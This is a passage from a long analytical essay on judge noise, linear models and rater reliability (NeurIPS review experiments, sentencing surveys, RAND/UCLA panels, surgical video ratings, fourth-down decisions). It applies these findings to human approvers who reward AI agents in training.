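The flat maximum is also less flat when the cues are negatively correlated. Suppose one person gives the first of two cues twice the weight of the second, and another person does the reverse. Their scores correlate at 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5, but only at 0.50 if the cues correlate at −0.5. Negative correlations are common after a selection process, because applicants or plans that are weak in one respect get through only by being strong in another. An approver who sees only plans that have survived an earlier screening therefore has to choose the weights more carefully.

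With enough data, fitting the weights becomes worthwhile. Doctors have long used a simple count for advanced Hodgkin's disease, the International Prognostic Score, which gives one point for each of seven warning signs, such as being 45 or older. Its developers used outcomes to choose the signs but weighted them equally. According to *Prognostication and Risk-Adapted Therapy of Hodgkin's Lymphoma Using Positron Emission Tomography*, the original paper estimated that 84% of patients with none of the signs would be free of progression after five years, compared with 42% of those with five or more. However, according to *Refining the risk stratification in advanced‐stage classical Hodgkin lymphoma*, the count has become less effective at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. In 2022, researchers built a new model from the records of 4,022 trial patients and tested it on 1,431 others. By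 Dawes's rule, 4,022 patients are enough to fit about 200 weights.

Simple sums work less well on raw images and text. No single pixel of a biopsy image indicates longer or shorter survival, so adding up pixels is useless until someone turns them into features, as Einhorn's pathologists did. Similarly, in a software agent's record of its work, deleting a file can be the right step in one situation and ruin the project in another. A learned value model can find such features and combinations if it has enough outcomes to learn from. Its advantage over simple sums should therefore be largest in programming, where results are plentiful, and smallest in tasks like the nutrition study.

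### When does a model of the judge beat the judge?

Random weights often do as well as an expert's own, but a model of the judge can still improve on the expert in person. The lens model equation shows when it will. Researchers fit two linear models to the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's ratings. They then calculate five correlations:

- rₐ, the validity of the judge's ratings;
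- Rₑ, how well the cues predict the outcome in a linear model;
- Rₛ, how well the cues predict the judge's ratings, which measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule;
- G, how closely the predictions of the two models agree;
- C, the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the ratings that the two models leave unexplained.

The equation is:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

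C is positive when the judge knows something relevant that the linear model misses, such as an extra cue or an interaction. A model of the judge loses that knowledge, but it is perfectly consistent, so its validity is G Rₑ. It does better than the judge when

C < G × Rₑ/√(1 − Rₑ²) × √((1 − Rₛ)/(1 + Rₛ))

Suppose a scientist who scores study plans has G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.8. A model of the scientist has a validity of 0.48.

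| Scientist's extra knowledge (C) | Scientist's validity | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Experts seem to predict almost as well as models of their own judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (the 2008 journal version counts 249). The average validity was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. But the judges were novices in 200 of the tasks, and most tasks took place in laboratories. In the 27 tasks with experts, the averages were 0.49 for the judges and 0.51 for the models. Even that small advantage may be overstated, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity from the lens model equation and didn't test the models on new cases.

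The experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. C was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). These results conflict with the claim by Dawes and colleagues that studies consistently find no relation between accuracy and the part of a judgment a linear model can't explain. That claim fits novices working from a list of numbers much better than it fits experts examining a case. The true difference is uncertain, though, because many of the experimental papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases.

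Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback, since professionals rarely get any. Across 52 tasks, replacing judges with models of their own judgments raised validity by 0.07 on average, with gains of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the model did better in 42 tasks, but their list of results shows 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses.

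Feedback seems to help judges mainly when it explains the task. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. They found no evidence that learning only the outcome of each case helped. Telling an approver that large studies hold up more often may therefore be more useful than sending them a list of failed replications.

### The loan officers

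In 1979, Dawes knew of one published case in which experts did better than models of themselves. Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Libby suggested that the officers were unusually skilled and that bankruptcy was an unusually clear outcome.

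Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Many of the ratios were highly skewed, and extreme values from a few firms can distort a linear model. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios before fitting the models, 72% of the models did better than their officers. Both analyses used the same officers and firms, so rescaling the ratios changed the result. Together, the analyses suggest that models fitted to the raw ratios were about as good as the officers, and models fitted to the rescaled ratios were slightly better.

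Neither side did best. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, compared with about 78% for formulas fitted to outcomes. Only nine of the 43 officers did better. (This comparison flatters the ratio if someone picked it after seeing which firms had failed.)

### When nobody has measured the outcome

Equal weights also require no outcome data, an advantage that matters more for foresight approval. Dawes's example is a department that wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers. It has no precise definition of a fulfilling career, and couldn't measure one until at least 20 years after the students graduate. But it can be fairly confident that ability and past accomplishment help, so it can standardise its measures of them and add them up.

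Critics objected that the studies covered only short-term outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses, and that experts might be better at predicting what matters in the long run. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than experts. His reply is a reasonable argument about the burden of proof, but it provides no evidence about long-run predictions.

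Denver used equal weights in 1974 to choose a bullet for its police. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, but opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they mainly named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

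The city council accepted the bullet with the highest total, which had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury. The experts were comparing actions, which is closer to an approver's job than predicting grades is. But the weights may not have mattered much. Only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet had a rival that was at least as good on both stopping power and safety and better on at least one. Any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

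A nutrition scientist could score study plans in the same way, by rating the size, control group and recruitment plan separately and adding up the ratings instead of giving one overall score. The method needs no replications, but without them nobody can check whether each rating should raise or lower the total. If the scientist gets one of these directions wrong, the validity of the total could be 0.19 instead of 0.44.

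## How much do experts disagree?

A scientist who rates a plan's size, control group and recruitment separately still uses judgment for each rating, and a colleague may rate them differently. A model of the scientist's judgments would remove only the inconsistency within them, not the disagreement with the colleague.

### Harshness, weighting and mood

*Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book they wrote with Daniel Kahneman, describes three sources of disagreement. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise). Judges also weigh the facts of a case differently (pattern noise), so one scientist forgives a small sample but not a weak control group, and another does the reverse. Finally, the same judge's assessments may change from day to day with tiredness or mood (occasion noise).

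A scientist's harshness cancels out if the same scientist scores both the small and the large study plan, but if different scientists score them, a plan can win just because a more lenient scientist read it. Day-to-day variation, like other random error, mostly averages out in training. Pattern noise does not average out when there is only one approver, so an agent trained by a scientist who undervalues control groups will learn to neglect them.

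### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. If two doctors each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two doctors would have a kappa of 0.5 if they agreed on 91% of the answers. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0, because agreement on the common verdict is no evidence that they would agree on the exceptions.

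Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than from judges disagreeing about the same case.

### Underwriters and judges

On the podcast Freakonomics, Kahneman described a noise audit at an insurance company in which several dozen underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average premium, but the real figure was about 50%. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of two quotes, $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony reported a 44% difference between analysts at an investment firm who valued the same company from the same accounts.

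Such an audit doesn't require knowing the correct premium, so developers could run one on their approvers years before any results arrive.

In 1979, interviewers asked US federal judges to sentence 16 invented offenders based on seven facts about each. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years, and Sibony and Sunstein put the difference between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years.

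The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the judges' overall harshness explained 21%. Most of the remaining 34% came from judges responding differently to the same facts, especially to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a 1974 study with a similar pattern, in which some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, and others were the reverse. In one case, the most and least severe sentences were more than 17 years apart.

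The judges in the 1979 survey might have agreed more if they had seen a full case file. But the invented cases made agreement easier because they used extremes, such as either no arrests or 12, and losses either under $1,000 or over $100,000.

### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Doctors reviewing a hospital death may have to decide whether better care would have prevented it. This means comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different action, which is close to estimating an advantage.

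*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) measured how closely trained reviewers agree on how preventable a death was. In the UK, 22 specialists reviewed 191 deaths, and in the US, 13 physicians reviewed 111. The intraclass correlation for a single review was 0.27 in the UK and 0.23 in the US, so about three-quarters of the variation was noise.

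Noise also made preventable deaths look more common. In about 9% of the UK reviews, the reviewer rated the death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the estimate fell below 1% of deaths. Extreme ratings usually came from reviewers judging ordinary cases unusually. An exceptionally high score for a study plan may likewise depend more on which scientist scored it than on the plan itself.

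Doctors agree more about what happened to a patient than about what someone should have done. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors reviewed the same 19 patient records. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only 0.03 on whether the harm was preventable. With so few records, the second figure could plausibly be as high as 0.55. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) found a similar difference when geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 313 frail older patients. Five ratings of outcomes had reliabilities above 0.40, but no rating of the care process did, and the process is all an approver has to go on.

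### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested its reviewers by sending about 10% of submitted papers to two independent committees. The reviewers' job is much like the approver's, since they judge whether research is worth publishing.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa was about 0.34. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

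The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a concern for using approval as reward because training pushes an agent towards the plans that approvers rate most highly.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the 2014 scores into the reviewers' shared view of the paper, each reviewer's overall harshness, and each reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The table compares their results with those for sentencing and hospital deaths.

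| Judgment | Shared view of the case | Judge's overall harshness | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison terms | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Preventable deaths, UK | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| Preventable deaths, US | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 46% | 9% | 46% |

The last column combines differences in weighting with day-to-day variation, because no judge saw the same case twice. It is larger than the harshness column in every row, so correcting for harsh and lenient judges would remove only the smaller part of the noise.

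Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers may partly explain the contrast, because it makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations are also only a rough measure of a paper's worth.

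### Agreement in AI training data

Many AI developers train on people's comparisons of two answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and all three agreed on 58% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people comparing answers to 300 prompts. Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as more people judge the same item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

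People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. If small steps differ only slightly in value, approvers may have trouble repeating their own judgments.

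Physicians have graded AI answers on a much larger scale. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of the answers, chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 35%, almost exactly as at NeurIPS. Differences in harshness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation. (Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 82% to disagreement over particular cases, but their model has no term for the individual answer, so this figure also includes real differences in quality.)

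Agreement was higher in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where ten physicians judged whether short clinical answers were correct.

For reasoning steps, agreement depends heavily on what annotators are asked. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators checked 18 AI solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians agreed on 85% of 5,763 steps in medical reasoning. But both started from the same machine-generated labels and could accept them unchanged, which probably raised their agreement.

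| Task | Judges per item | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better research report | 3 experts | 71% | 0.43 |
| Check a medical answer against a criterion | Usually 2 physicians | 78% | About 0.36 |
| Decide whether a clinical answer is correct | 10 physicians | 84% | 0.61 |
| Mark errors in medical reasoning steps | 2 physicians | 85% | 0.69 |
| Find the first error in a physics solution | 6 annotators | 43% | – |

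Three people who labelled errors in puzzle solutions for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) agreed about 91% of the time, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because it isn't corrected for chance agreement.

Better instructions can reduce disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, for example by telling annotators to focus on major errors, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

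None of these labels measures foresight. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step instead of the step most responsible for the final answer, because they expected people to judge responsibility less reliably. A foresight approver has to make a similar causal judgment before the answer exists.

### The reliability ceiling

Disagreement limits how accurate individual judges can be. Suppose a judge gives a plan a score of T + E, where T is the average score all qualified judges would give it and E is this judge's difference from that average. Suppose also that E is unrelated to T and to the outcome.

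1. The reliability p is the share of the variance in scores that comes from T.
2. E adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with the outcome. The validity of a single judge's scores is therefore √p times the validity of T.
3. The validity of T can't exceed 1, so the judge's validity can't exceed √p.

The UK doctors' reliability of 0.27 limits their validity to 0.52. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, each doctor would identify the more preventable of two deaths only about 67% of the time, even if the doctors' shared view were perfect.

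The limit applies to typical judges, but an individual can exceed it when E is related to the outcome. For example, a scientist who knows that the recruitment clinic has closed will disagree with colleagues for a good reason.

A model trained on many people's judgments can also do better than any one of those people. If it learned the experts' shared view without their individual quirks, it could match the majority more often than two experts match each other. The experts' 71% agreement therefore isn't necessarily an upper bound for models trained on their labels, though *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats it as a practical one.

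### Pooling several judges

Averaging the scores of k independent judges leaves the variance of T unchanged and divides the variance of E by k. If a single judge has reliability p, the average has reliability

p / (p + (1 − p)/k) = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of 0.25, close to that of the doctors reviewing deaths, reaching 0.8 requires averaging 12 independent reviews. The table shows the effect of adding judges when each has a reliability of 0.3. Its last column assumes that half of the judges' agreement comes from the plan's true quality and half from a shared but irrelevant liking for polished writing. It ignores luck in the outcome.

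| Judges | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Validity if judges share a liking for polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Five judges are much better than one in both cases. But when the judges all favor polish, even an unlimited number can't exceed 0.71, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

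The formula also requires judges to work independently. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a single NeurIPS reviewer has a reliability of about 0.5 after correcting for harshness, and they find this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, so by the pooling formula their averages should have correlated at about 0.75. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 implies that a single reviewer's reliability is only about 0.3.

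One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other and so agreed more with each other than with outsiders. Something similar happened when 13 physicians discussed patient records in pairs. The reliability of their ratings of overall care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs. Approvers who discuss a plan before scoring it may therefore seem more reliable than they are. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony advises having people judge separately and then averaging their answers.

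### Agreement on the wrong answer

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and both choose badly. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one of the committees would have had good reason to think the decision was clear.

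The same caution applies to AI judges. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, well above the human figure. This makes their labels more reliable, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes. A fixed formula is the extreme case, because it always gives the same plan the same score, even if one of its cues has the wrong sign.

Some inconsistency can be useful when errors are unavoidable. Cortes and Lawrence argue that variation between reviewers may stop a conference from always rejecting a particular type of paper. Similarly, a panel that judges an agent in training is safer if its members have different blind spots than if they all share one.

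### Disagreement over values

Two judges could give different sentences without either misjudging the offender, because they may have different goals. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what each sentence was meant to achieve. Across all the cases, the goal was deterring other people in 33% of answers, deterring the offender in 23%, keeping the offender off the streets in 18%, rehabilitation in 15% and retribution in 11%. A majority named the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. (The paper's text gives the number as three, but its table shows four.)

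Whether a nutrition finding will hold up is a question with a right answer. Whether a study is useful may not be, because one scientist may want dependable results and another may want new ideas. Suppose half of the approvers belong to each group and they score three plans:

| Plan | Approvers who want dependable results | Approvers who want new ideas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a well-known study | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
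| Test a bold idea | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Slightly extend a well-known study | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent learns to propose the slight extension every time, although nobody ranks it first. This may be a fair compromise for a single study, but it is a poor one for a programme that could have run some studies of each kind. If 70% of the approvers want dependable results, the first plan averages 0.66 and wins every time, so the other 30% get nothing they wanted. Recruiting more approvers makes the average more precise, but the result still depends on the mix of people recruited.

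The usual statistics can't distinguish these differences from mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas warn that reducing physicians' labels to a single correct answer can make a model that sided with the minority look wrong. Developers can get some evidence by asking the same people again, since a preference that reverses after three days probably doesn't reflect a settled value. They can also supply missing facts. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical. This suggests some of their disagreement came from missing information, though the distinction explained only about 3% of the variation.

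Another option is to separate predictions from preferences, as Hammond and Adelman did when they had ballistics experts rate Denver's bullets and asked policymakers what mattered. Scientists could separately predict how likely a finding is to hold up and how much it would change what researchers believe. Developers can reasonably average each set of predictions, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each set.

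## Can experts judge an action before its results are known?

Scientists who estimate how likely a finding is to hold up are predicting the outcome of one case. An approver instead has to judge how much better one plan is than the alternatives, which is hard both to do and to check. If the scientist approves the large nutrition study, a replication a year later can show whether its finding held up, but nobody will see how the small study of the same question would have turned out.

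Researchers get around this by comparing similar cases in which people happened to act differently, assigning the actions at random, or estimating each action's value from many past cases. Random assignment gives the most trustworthy answers, but few studies of expert ratings use it.

### Panels that rate heart procedures

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method asks a panel of doctors to rate a procedure from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate) for many imaginary patients, described by their symptoms, test results and current treatment. Panels call a procedure appropriate when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide enough margin, so the rating is a rough judgment of advantage.

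In *Underuse of coronary revascularization procedures in patients considered appropriate candidates for revascularization*, Hemingway and colleagues (2001) checked experts' ratings of whether a heart procedure was appropriate for patients at three London hospitals. A panel of nine, including four cardiologists and three heart surgeons, gave its ratings before the study recruited anyone. Doctors then treated the 2,552 patients without regard to the ratings. The panel considered bypass surgery appropriate for 1,353 of them, but 26% of these received only medical treatment. Over a median of 30 months, those 26% died or had a non-fatal heart attack at about four times the rate of the patients who had the surgery.

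The study shows less than this large difference suggests, because nobody assigned the treatments at random. Suppose surgery does nothing at all, and doctors simply avoid operating on frail people. Among 1,000 patients whom the panel considers suitable, the numbers might look like this:

| | Surgery | Medical treatment only |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients (5% have a bad outcome) | 720 | 80 |
| Frail patients (30% have a bad outcome) | 20 | 180 |
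| All bad outcomes | 42 of 740 (5.7%) | 58 of 260 (22.3%) |

Useless surgery would then appear to cut the risk by a factor of four. Real doctors probably don't sort patients this sharply, and researchers can adjust for recorded frailty. The surgery may well explain part of the difference, but we can't tell from the study how much.

The same London panel rated angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Death rates were highest among patients for whom the panel thought the examination appropriate (6.7%), lower where the panel was uncertain (5.5%) and lowest where it thought the examination inappropriate (4.8%). The panel had recognised who was seriously ill. That is a useful prediction about the patients, but it doesn't show that the examination helped those the panel would have sent for it.

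The randomised trial ISCHEMIA later provided a fairer test. It assigned patients with stable heart disease either to an early invasive strategy, meaning a procedure to restore blood flow where possible, or to drugs first. Slater, Maron and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Appropriate Use Criteria for Coronary Revascularization*, matched 1,833 participants to 36 scenarios from the criteria that American cardiologists use. In most scenarios, patients in the invasive group felt better after a year. The benefit depended on whether patients had symptoms to begin with. Among those who did, the odds of a better score for chest pain were 2.26 times as high with the invasive strategy. Among those who did not, the odds were 1.16 times as high, which is compatible with no benefit. Diabetes, the number of diseased arteries, and the location and complexity of the disease did not identify the patients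 who gained most.

The criteria therefore included one cue that mattered a great deal and several that didn't. The trial also found no evidence that early procedures prevented deaths or heart attacks among its 5,179 patients over a median of 3.2 years, according to *Revascularization and Medical Therapy for Chronic Coronary Syndromes*. This is a good reason to distrust a fourfold difference from a study without random assignment. It doesn't refute the London result, though, because the trial excluded patients with severe narrowing of the left main artery, for whom bypass surgery matters most.

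Ratings of carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears the arteries in the neck to prevent strokes, did better. A panel rated the operation before the results of the main randomised trials were published. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, found that the trials confirmed the ratings for 44 kinds of patient and refuted none. These 44 accounted for almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, so most of the panel's ratings remained untested. Even so, this is the clearest case of experts judging an action correctly before the decisive results were known.

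The panel was less consistent than this record suggests. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked the same experts to estimate the chances of important outcomes with and without the operation for 45 kinds of patient. The experts' overall ratings often disagreed with ratings calculated from their own estimates. Either they had combined their estimates badly, as experts often do, or they had considered something that wasn't on the list of outcomes.

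### Surgeons on video

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit a typical video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons scored each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the scores with the outcomes of 10,343 patients.

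Surgeons in the bottom quarter had nearly three times as many complications as those in the top quarter. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (2016), Scally, Varban and colleagues then looked at how 3,631 patients were doing a year after the operation.

| Outcome | Top-rated quarter | Bottom-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
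| Further operations | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Excess weight lost after one year | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Sleep apnoea resolved after one year | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Diabetes resolved after one year | 72.8% | 78.8% |

The ratings predicted whether the operation would go wrong, but not whether it would achieve its purpose. An agent trained on them might learn to operate more safely without improving its patients' long-term health.

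The ratings also predicted complications poorly for a simpler operation, sleeve gastrectomy. According to *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, surgeons whom colleagues had rated highly for gastric bypass had a complication rate of 5.7% for the sleeve operation, compared with 5.5% for those rated lowest. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, used ratings of the sleeve operation itself and still found no significant correlation between 25 surgeons' ratings and their overall complication rates, although the better-rated surgeons had fewer haemorrhages, obstructions and repeat operations. When almost any competent surgeon can perform an operation safely, outcomes differ little between surgeons, which leaves little for ratings to predict.

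These studies rated surgeons, and each quarter of the Michigan group contained only five surgeons. A surgeon with a high score may also have a more experienced team or work in a better hospital. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study closer to step-by-step approval, in which raters scored videos of 61 individual stomach operations. The odds of a major early complication were about 6.5 times as high after a low-scoring operation, though the plausible range is 1.6 to 26.

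Video shows raters the immediate effects of each action, so none of these judgments is pure foresight. A rater who sees a vessel start to bleed, for example, has already seen part of the result. An approver reading a study plan can't see any of its effects.

### Watching teachers

Classroom observation has a much weaker record. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Gates Foundation, ran what was probably the largest test. For its 2012 report, *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, about 900 trained raters used five scoring systems to assess 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 teachers. On state mathematics tests, pupils with teachers in the top quarter on one of these systems finished 2.6 months of learning ahead of those with teachers in the bottom quarter. The gap grew to 7.6 months when the project combined observations with pupil surveys and past test results from the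 teachers' classes.

The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compared several ways of predicting how much a teacher's pupils would improve. These are the correlations for middle-school English:

| Basis for the prediction | State tests | Tests of higher-order skills |
|---|---|---|
| Four observations alone | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Observations, pupil surveys and past test gains, weighted equally | 0.53 | 0.33 |
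| The same three, weighted to predict state tests | 0.69 | 0.29 |

If these quantities follow bell curves, four observations would pick the better of two teachers, as judged by state tests, 54% of the time, and the best formula would do so 74% of the time. That formula gave observations a weight of 2%, and their weight never exceeded 9% in any of the grades and subjects.

But much of the formula's advantage comes from using past results on a test to predict future results on the same test. On the harder tests of higher-order skills, the formula scored 0.29 and observations alone scored 0.25, while equal weights did better than both. Similarly, a learned value model can look much better than a human judge on the measure used to train it, but only slightly better on the goal its developers care about.

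Disagreement between raters explains only part of the low correlations. *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012) reports that a score from a single lesson had a reliability of 0.14 to 0.37, and an average over four lessons had a reliability of 0.39 to 0.67. Even a reliability of 0.39 would allow a correlation of up to 0.62 with teachers' test gains, but the actual correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.34 after the project corrected for noise in the gains. Much of what the raters agreed on therefore had little to do with the tests.

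That may be because nobody had asked them to predict the tests. Gargani and Strong (2014), in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper*, point out that most observation systems start from standards of good teaching and don't mainly aim to predict pupils' results. They tried a six-item list instead. After four hours of training, raters who watched 20 minutes of one lesson identified effective teachers at least as well as raters using popular systems with ten times as many items. This suggests asking approvers whether a plan will produce a finding that holds up, rather than whether it is a good plan.

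The MET project also assigned classes to teachers at random in its second year. The combined measure predicted pupils' results accurately on average, which is good evidence that it had identified differences between teachers and not just between their pupils. Guarino and Stacy note that the project apparently made no new observations after the random assignment, so it could not test observations equally well.

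### Football coaches on fourth down

American football allows a direct comparison between experts' choices and an estimated value function. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it fails, the opponent takes over where the ball lies. On fourth down, most teams kick rather than try to advance, either for a field goal worth three points or to push the opponent further back.

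Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize*, used 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 professional games to estimate what it is worth to have the ball at each point on the field. The value of a situation is the expected difference in points from then on:

V(s) = E[P + B × V(s′)]

P is the net points the team scores before the next situation, s′. B is 1 if the team still has the ball then and −1 if the opponent has it. This is a learned value model like those developers use in reinforcement learning, except that it stores a value for each of 101 situations instead of using a neural network.

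Suppose a team is two yards from the opponent's goal line on fourth down. A field goal is almost certain. A touchdown is worth about seven points and succeeds about three times in seven, so both choices are worth about three points immediately. The difference lies in what happens next:

- After either score, the team kicks the ball to the opponent, which costs about 0.6 points. The field goal is therefore worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and the touchdown 7 − 0.6 = 6.4.
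- After a failed attempt, the opponent has the ball two yards from its own goal line, which is such a bad position that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed.
- Going for the touchdown is therefore worth 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6, compared with 2.4 for the field goal.

Teams in this position should try for the touchdown even if the attempt succeeds only about 18% of the time, but they kicked all nine times the position came up. Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average.

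Coaches objected that a model based on averages can't capture a particular match, according to Scientific American. They may know that a key player is tired or that the opposing defence is unusually strong, but such knowledge should sometimes favour kicking and sometimes favour going for it. On the 1,604 fourth downs where the model rated kicking higher, coaches went for it nine times. Almost all their departures from the model were kicks when it rated going for it higher, which looks much more like a bias than like private information.

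A more serious weakness of the model is that teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate the results from third-down plays. Aaron Schatz of the website Football Outsiders told Scientific American that defences would also change how they played if attempts became common, which would alter the success rate. Romer considered several such complications and concluded that none changed the main result. At the two-yard line, the true success rate was 43% and the break-even point was 18%, so the estimate could be badly wrong and still favour trying for the touchdown.

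Coaches had strong incentives to get this right, since they earned about $3 million and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year. Romer leaves open whether they misjudged the situation or had other aims. A coach who wants to keep the job may reasonably prefer a choice that nobody will criticise.

### Outcome bias

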